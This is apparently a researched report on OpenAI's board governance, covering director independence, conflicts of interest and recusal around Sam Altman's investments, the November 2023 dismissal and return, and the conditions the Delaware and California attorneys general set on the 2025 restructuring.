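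At OpenAI the nonprofit formally controls the business, but the business could also influence the nonprofit. After Altman's return, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to examine whether the nonprofit had come under the effective control of the for-profit company. A director could pass every test of personal independence and still sit on a nonprofit board that no longer dared to overrule the business.

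Ties to government are easy to miss because governments are not usually shareholders, and the exchanges have no special rule for former officials. Paul Nakasone, a director of OpenAI, led the National Security Agency until 2024. Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House, sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Both companies value national security experience, with good reason, but a government can be both a developer's regulator and its customer. It might also become an owner. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A director who wanted to keep friends in that administration could find it hard to vote against a military contract, and an independence test based on payments would not detect that conflict.

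The tests are even less useful for judging independence from social and intellectual movements. Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board in 2019, led Open Philanthropy, which had pledged OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and often gives AI risk a high priority. Karnofsky was also married to Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. An exchange test might have counted the marriage, depending on how senior her job was, but it would not have counted the tie to the movement and probably not the donation.

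Believing that AI is dangerous is not a conflict of interest, just as wanting to cure disease is not one for a hospital trustee. A director's loyalty to the AI safety movement's other projects is a better reason for concern, especially if one of them is a competitor. A board whose members all share the same friends and assumptions is also a concern, whether they want to slow AI down or speed it up, because they may all make the same mistake. A test that examines each director separately can't detect this risk.

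### OpenAI's voting rule of 2019

OpenAI once tried to write independence from profit into its rules. In March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit board's control, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI (2019) said that only a minority of directors could hold "financial stakes in the partnership" at one time, and that "only board members without such stakes can vote" when the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as in decisions about payouts to them.

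The two parts of the rule depended on each other. The board had eight members, so no more than three could hold stakes, and at least five would always be able to vote. Without that limit, there might have been nobody left to decide. The voting restriction was also needed because directors with stakes could otherwise have held the deciding votes whenever the others disagreed.

The rule in the announcement covered stakes in the partnership but not in its customers, suppliers or competitors, so a director could have owned a competitor and still voted. It did not treat salaries from the partnership as a stake, although three directors were employees there. Reid Hoffman was a director and his charitable foundation was an investor, but the announcement left unclear whether the foundation's investment counted as his stake. It also didn't name anyone to decide when interests "may conflict", which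 could matter a lot if a director with a stake described a release as a purely technical question. A director who couldn't vote could apparently still join the discussion and try to persuade those who could.

Even so, OpenAI's old rule was better for a company with a mission than any the exchanges have. In November 2023, *Non-profit motives* described OpenAI's directors as representing humanity instead of its financial backers, and counted three of the six, including D'Angelo, as independent. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the partnership's capped returns with ordinary stock. It now calls ten of the Foundation's 11 directors independent, but its description of the structure doesn't give the test it used or mention a voting rule like the old one. The attorneys general require directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but this condition doesn't restrict what directors may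 own.

### Should directors go without shares?

The main argument for directors without equity is that they wouldn't lose money by voting for something that lowers the company's value. If delaying a model for six months made the company 10% less valuable, a director with $20 million of stock would lose $2 million by voting for the delay. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued for a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors, and for tight limits on private financial interests in OpenAI. Anthropic applies the idea to its trustees by paying them only for their time.

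But a director without stock would also lose no money by leaving the safety report unread. Companies usually pay people in stock to make them care how the business does, and a director who doesn't care about the company is also unlikely to serve the public well.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is answerable to neither. Shareholders can at least see whether the share price has fallen, but it is much harder to tell whether a director has been good for humanity. A lazy or misguided director can defend almost any decision as good for the mission.

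Morley and colleagues, who helped Anthropic design its trust, say that the trust's structure balances independence with accountability. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their peers reassess them often, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but the public, for whose benefit the trustees are meant to act, cannot. The trustees therefore answer mostly to each other and to people with money in the company.

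Directors without stock have better financial incentives on the decisions that matter most for safety. They may put in less effort, but that is easier to fix than their lack of accountability. A company can pay a good flat fee, expect several days of work a month and turn down candidates who already have demanding jobs. Directors also risk their reputations if they are inattentive and a disaster follows, whether or not they own shares. Accountability is the more serious problem, and giving directors shares would solve it only by making them accountable to shareholders.

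Lacking a financial stake in a company doesn't make someone care about its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its trustees could have no commercial interests and still not push very hard on the risks he worries about most.

### What recusal can fix

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024, but he has large investments in companies that do business with it. A document shown in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, listed his holdings in nine such companies, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. They included $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion and $633 million in the payments company Stripe. Musk accused him of self-dealing, ten Republican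 attorneys general asked the SEC to look into his conduct, and a congressional committee asked about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. Altman rejected Musk's claims and said he had recused himself from key discussions.

Mint notes that listed companies typically bar their top executives from holding large outside stakes and pay them in company stock. OpenAI did neither with Altman. Not giving a chief executive equity can be good for a mission, but if his wealth is invested in the company's business partners, it replaces one conflict of interest with several others.

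The size of a stake matters as well as its existence. Altman owned a $3.2 million stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but that stake was less than 0.1% of his net worth, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. Helion is a much more serious case. If the court's figure for his stake used Helion's $5.4 billion valuation, Altman owned about 31% of the company.

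Recusal works reasonably well on a single contract, provided that the conflict is known and other people can decide without the conflicted person. Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of a 2024 agreement for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, and that he hadn't signed it. But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it as a good deal, so he had helped to get the deal considered before he recused himself. Musk's lawyer made a similar objection to OpenAI's 2024 content deal with Reddit, saying that Altman had led the negotiations while owning a large stake in Reddit. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms, and called this a "standard corporate recusal".

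Later, according to Mint, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. On the same assumption, his stake would have been worth about $11 billion before dilution. Some employees avoided the internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. Staff can still know what a chief executive wants when he has recused himself. OpenAI refused to invest, which is evidence that its checks can work. But it agreed to a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion cited that contract when it approached other investors.

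Directors can't recuse themselves over a conflict of interest when the board has no decision to make. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion, a person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried. OpenAI's board had no vote on that request, even though SoftBank had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy.

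Recusal also leaves fewer directors to vote. OpenAI Group's board has nine voting members. If D'Angelo, Taylor, Vélez and Vince all sat out a decision about prices for business customers, three of the remaining five could decide it, without the directors who know most about being a customer. If every director shared a conflict, such as owning stock that would gain from an early release, recusal would leave nobody to vote.

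All of this depends on directors knowing what their colleagues own. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 thought he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to work out how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. After his return, OpenAI's new board said it had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest.

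## What did the events of November 2023 show about independent directors?

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI began 2023 with nine members and had six by the summer. Reid Hoffman left in March to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month, as Musk was setting up a rival developer. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president.

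These departures made it possible to dismiss Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, testified in October 2025 that he had considered dismissing him for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman would have been a minority on a board of nine, but they were a majority once Hoffman and Zilis had left. Good conflict-of-interest rules encourage directors like Hoffman and Zilis to leave, and on a small board their departure can change who is in control.

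Three of the remaining six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair. The other three were independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the six had been unable to agree on whom to add. If each group of three voted together, it could block the other's candidates.

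The independent directors couldn't dismiss Altman by themselves, because three of six directors are not a quorum under Delaware's default rule. They needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever joined them.

### The case against Altman

Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was one of the starting points, according to Fortune (2026). She said the cause was "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than a single event. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had concerns about how Altman ran the company. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she had approached the board in the weeks before the dismissal, though Murati told OpenAI's staff that directors had come to her.

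The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He also sent a memo criticising Brockman, which may explain why *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation published in 2026, describes about seventy pages of memos. Sutskever kept the memos from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

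The memo relied heavily on Murati and fell well short of an investigation. Most or all of its screenshots came from her. Sutskever wrote in it that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, but he didn't check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever also suggested several employees the directors might want to talk to, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so.

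The directors had some evidence of their own. In October 2023, Toner and colleagues published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified about an episode in which Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. This was much better evidence for the independent directors than the memo, since McCauley knew what she had and hadn't said. The charge was also very serious, because a chief executive who can mislead directors about each other can influence who oversees him. Altman said in March 2024 that he should have shown more grace and care in dealing with a former director who he had believed was harming OpenAI.

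D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the decision on 16 November. They had asked Murati to become interim chief executive, but hadn't raised their concerns with Altman or told Brockman what they were planning. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

On 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

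### Five days in November

Brockman lost his seat on the board but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. On Saturday Lightcap told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about the company's finances, safety or security. This was meant to reassure them, but it also made the dismissal harder to understand.

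Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible view of a charity's duties, because a mission can outlast a company or even require its closure. But it was a terrible answer to give people worried about their jobs and savings, and employees quoted it in their letter to the board. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these weren't among them.

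In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors they might be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She considered this an attempt to intimidate them.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors being much more supportive, especially Toner. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had started the talks, which ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. The merger may have been a reasonable way to protect the mission, but it would have handed the company to a rival while the directors were struggling to keep its staff.

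The board also lost the support of its interim chief executive. Murati quickly began trying to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for Altman's return, but they had very little legal power. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote to remove a director. The company had also told investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation. Some investors looked into suing the board.

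Many employees had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Thrive was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year.

Late on Sunday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report drawing on Forbes, notes that Nadella also publicly offered to hire any OpenAI staff who left. Microsoft was unusually well placed to do this because it supplied OpenAI's computing power, already had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and lacked only the people.

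On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They also asked for two new lead independent directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also signed and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

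On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In return for the old board's agreement, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an outside review of what had happened.

By ordinary tests of independence, OpenAI's board was more independent after the crisis than before it. None of its three members worked for the company, while half of the old board had. But Taylor and Summers got their seats through a negotiation with the chief executive they were supposed to oversee, and two of the three independent directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

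### What the law firm found

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal of Altman and Brockman. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It had thought that removing him would ease management problems and had not expected to destabilise the company.

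The summary is not clear on whether the dismissal was justified. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have fired him. That seems too strong, because boards can dismiss chief executives without being obliged to, and often do so because they no longer trust them.

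WilmerHale also concluded that the public statement of 17 November accurately described the board's reasons. This supports the directors' claim that they dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour rather than for an undisclosed reason, but it doesn't establish that he had been dishonest. As Gerut noted, the summary didn't explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the dismissal.

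OpenAI has not published the full findings, so outsiders can't compare them with the memo or with what the former directors have said since. Taylor and Summers, who were on the committee that received the findings, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. That deal would have been hard to defend if the review had found that the old board was right. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he also said he was too removed from the review to judge it.

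### The directors' accounts

Toner gave the fullest early account of the directors' reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, even though he kept presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI.

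A board responsible for the safety of a company's models should probably hear about a public release before it happens, and ownership of an investment fund is an obvious thing to disclose. But both examples are less clear than they sound. OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a type of model that was already available, and few of them expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement that gave him no personal financial interest in it.

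Toner repeated the claim about ChatGPT under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

McCauley's testimony fits with this. She joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investor pressure, but that structure could work only if management kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She described repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing that others in the company were copying his dishonesty.

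Murati's evidence may be the most useful, because she criticised Altman and also helped to bring him back. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her complaint that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026), she also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, Murati said no.

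Sutskever's memo had contained a similar allegation about a model called GPT-4 Turbo, also based on what Murati told him. He admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

This evidence seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Both can be true if the directors were worried that they couldn't believe what Altman said about safety reviews, and not that a particular model was dangerous. A loss of trust was still close to being a safety problem, because the board depended on management for its safety information.

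Sutskever may have acted out of personal grievance. On 19 November 2023 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss, over various issues. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces part of the message, which became evidence in Musk's case. Microsoft wanted Altman back, but Sutskever did have a personal stake in the dispute, since his memo complained that Altman had undermined him and set another researcher against him. The three outside directors also needed his vote.

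David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, and can't accept one who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed the facts they gave him were true. But his general point about what boards may do isn't very controversial, and it is consistent with WilmerHale's summary.

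The trial did not establish whether Altman had misled the board or whether the board was right to dismiss him. Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched insiders, and the jury found in May 2026 that he had brought them too late. DW reported that the judge accepted this advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, while Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The former directors' testimony is better evidence than a podcast because it was sworn and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it, but no court has ruled on whether it was accurate.

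When asked in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner replied "of course" and said that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we're in pretty bad shape".

### Why the board lost

Almost everyone agrees that the process was poor. WilmerHale criticised the board for acting without notice, an inquiry or a hearing, and Sutskever, who took part, called the process rushed. As a result, the directors were left with a memo full of second-hand claims, which nobody would publicly support. When staff asked what Altman had done, the directors offered only a sentence about his candour.

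The directors had a reason to hurry. Sutskever thought that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard of them, and Toner has said much the same about the dismissal itself. Interviewing a dozen employees would have risked a leak. But the directors could have prepared a convincing explanation for staff and Microsoft without telling anyone else, and it's hard to see what they gained by not having one ready before the announcement.

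Sutskever blamed the rush on inexperience "in board matters". WilmerHale's finding that the board didn't expect to destabilise the company supports his explanation, as does his admission that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, even though he had worked with them for years. The outside directors had even less basis for predicting how employees would react, as he met Toner and McCauley only infrequently. Inexperience isn't a full explanation, however. D'Angelo had run Quora for more than a decade and had earlier been Facebook's chief technology officer, so he must have known that employees can be loyal to a founder.

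The board's lack of information explains the months before the dismissal better than the days after it. If the testimony of Toner and McCauley is right, the board had trouble learning what the company was doing and came to depend on two executives for its case against Altman. Both executives then signed the letter calling for his return. The case might have survived their reversal if the board had had more first-hand evidence. The directors were partly responsible for this weakness, since a board that keeps learning about important events late can demand regular reports or hire someone to investigate. Even so, by 16 November they had enough information to be sure of their decision, but they lacked evidence that would persuade other people.

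OpenAI's directors reversed their decision to dismiss Altman because the company might soon have had only about 70 employees left. The other 700 would have been at Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to the technology. The board's legal power to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, and WilmerHale later confirmed it. The directors could have refused to resign, kept Shear as chief executive and let people leave.

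Murati's testimony supports this explanation most directly. She said that OpenAI had been in catastrophic danger of falling apart, and that she feared its researchers would go to Google DeepMind or to Musk's company xAI. She planned to hold the company together partly by rallying employees around Microsoft and another large partner, Salesforce. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted quickly. She has an interest in presenting her change of sides as a rescue, but the number of signatures makes her fear believable.

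The letter is weaker evidence that the staff trusted Altman. In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman attributed their support to his having brought together people motivated by the same mission. Some surely were. But Murati signed despite her complaints about him, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Others may have been thinking about the share sale, or about how it would look to be among the few who hadn't signed. A signature from someone who thinks the company will collapse without Altman is very little evidence that he was honest with his board.

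The threat of mass resignation also depends on coordination. An employee who quits alone mostly harms their own career. If 700 leave together for a company that has promised to hire them, they may lose almost nothing, and each person who signs makes it safer for the next to sign. Senior people matter a great deal at the start. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising how much her own choice would determine the outcome.

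The process therefore mattered, even if the board finally lost because staff could leave. If Murati had publicly supported the directors and they had had an explanation ready on the Friday afternoon, they might have kept enough employees to survive the weekend. They might still have lost, given Microsoft's offer and an $86 billion share sale, and there has been no second case at a frontier AI developer for comparison.

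The independent directors held no shares, so they could dismiss Altman weeks before the share sale without losing money themselves. But a rule about directors' investments could not have made the employees as indifferent to the share price as the directors were, and the board would have had very little left to control if the employees had gone.

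## How did OpenAI rebuild its board, and what did two attorneys general require?

The three-person board that took Altman back in November 2023 had to arrange a review of the dismissal, find more directors and reassure Microsoft. Two years later OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions, several of which concern who may sit on its boards.

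### From three directors to eleven

When Altman returned, Microsoft got a board observer, who could read the board's papers and join its discussions but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for it not to need one. Investigations into its ties with OpenAI by competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain may have been a bigger reason. Giving up the seat probably made little difference to the board's independence, because Microsoft had influence without it. In November 2023, before it had an observer, Microsoft helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

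In March 2024 the board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo. Altman rejoined at the same time, but Brockman did not. Altman was the only employee on the seven-member board, so the outside directors could now dismiss him without an insider's vote.

OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created more board committees, including one on mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline was the most direct response to the board's problem in 2023, when the outside directors got much of their case against Altman from two executives. Directors who hear from many employees are harder to mislead. But OpenAI's announcement didn't say whether reports would go first to directors or to managers, and the hotline wouldn't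 have helped the old board if its reports had gone only to the chief executive.

Paul Nakasone joined the board in June 2024, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, in August 2024, and Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. Two directors left in 2025. Simo gave up her seat to become an OpenAI executive, and in July 2026 she announced that she would become an adviser, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser*. Summers resigned in November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released emails showing how long he had stayed in touch with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither seems to have left over a disagreement about OpenAI.

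OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026) and appointed two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, the next month. Dina called their arrival the clearest sign yet in the company's governance that a listing was coming. Before he ran BNY, Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer and treasurer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The Brazilian business site NeoFeed, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he would chair OpenAI's audit committee. Listed companies need an audit committee that understands accounts and financial controls, and Vince's experience makes him very well prepared to lead one.

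The Foundation has 11 directors, including Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The dates below are for the nonprofit's board, because the company's current board has existed only since October 2025.

| Director | Joined | Background | Boards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair of both) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs Sierra | Both |
| Sam Altman | 2015; rejoined March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | Both |
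| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Both |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general; led the National Security Agency | Both |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation only; observer at the company |
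| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Runs Global Infrastructure Partners | Both |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Both |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chairman and chief executive of BNY | Both |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Foundation only; observer at the company |

The rebuilt board is much more experienced than the one that dismissed Altman, and only one of its members is an employee. But the nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, and Altman was already back on the board when it chose six of the other ten directors. The stock exchanges' rules on independent nominating committees don't apply to OpenAI while it is private.

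### How the attorneys general got involved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the plan, pointed out that the attorneys general would have lost nearly all of their power over the business once a charity no longer controlled it.

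Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could intervene because OpenAI holds charitable assets in his state.

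In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said its board had made the decision after serious deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI also accused Musk of a campaign of "harassment and misinformation." Jennings's office says OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI gave up its original plan only after talks with two officials who could have sued to stop it.

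OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. The two states' conditions are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

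### The power to appoint and remove

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them. Shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than three of the current nine in any twelve months.

Shareholders can't choose the replacements, so they have something like a veto over individual directors. A director who annoyed investors by delaying a profitable model might lose their seat, but the Foundation could appoint someone with the same views. Removing a director will get easier if the Foundation's stake shrinks. With one vote per share, a fall from 26% to 15% would lower the votes needed from about 90% of the other shares to about 78%.

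The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts as long as it holds them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell most of its assets, or, with some exceptions, to create new shares that vote in board elections. Without such protections, a company could leave a controlling owner's rights intact and still make them worthless, for example by moving the business into another company.

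OpenAI appears to have met this condition. A first-year review by Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation still held the shares and the powers that come with them. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that they will remain in place after a stock market listing.

The same powers could protect the directors instead of the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk. If most of the Foundation's directors cared mainly about the company's commercial success, their control would still shield them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, but the public would not benefit.

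### A majority of independent directors

Most of the company's directors must be independent. The memorandum defines independent directors as people who are not employees or managers and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment".

This test is stricter than the stock exchanges' tests in that it covers any interest that could affect a director's judgment, including a large shareholding or a stake in a rival, even if the director has no ties to management. But it has no automatic bars, so a director who left a job at OpenAI last month could pass it now if the rest of the board trusted them. The same director would fail the New York Stock Exchange's test for almost three more years.

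The company's board decides whether its own members meet the test. In 2025, Not For Private Gain worried that the board would read the words too narrowly, and by September 2026 the group rated this condition "potentially noncompliant". It accepted that Altman is the only manager on the board, but argued that most directors have business ties that could matter when the mission and the company's finances conflict.

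OpenAI has nine voting directors, so five must be independent. Altman can't be one of them, so the company would breach the condition if four of the other eight failed the test. Five of those eight run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its spending: D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Taylor, Vélez and Vince. A strict reader could fail four of them. But it would be harsh to fail the heads of two large banks because their banks use ChatGPT. If both pass, the board still has at least five independent directors, the minimum it needs, provided nobody questions the independence of Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone or Seligman.

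OpenAI probably meets the condition on any reading that allows small customers. This would be easier to confirm if the company published its findings on each director and its reasons, as Not For Private Gain has asked. OpenAI lists the Foundation's directors other than Altman as independent, but the condition applies to the company's board and requires that board to make its own decision.

The company must also have three committees, made up only of independent directors, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that all three existed or of who was on them. The reports about Vince suggest that the audit committee exists. The nominating committee has little power, since the Foundation appoints the company's directors and the committee can only recommend names.

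These conditions may matter more if OpenAI lists its shares. Because the Foundation appoints the whole board, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, and the exchange would not require it to have a majority of independent directors. The agreements with the attorneys general would still require one. They don't require one on the Foundation's own board, but this makes little difference for now because the same people sit on both boards.

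### Only the mission, on safety and security

Under OpenAI's charter, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they deal with safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance different interests doesn't apply to these issues. The rule also covers everything directors do as members of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

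Many critics of the restructuring think this provision is the best part of it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, called it one of two "silver linings", according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. Directors can no longer justify releasing a model they think is dangerous by citing a duty to investors.

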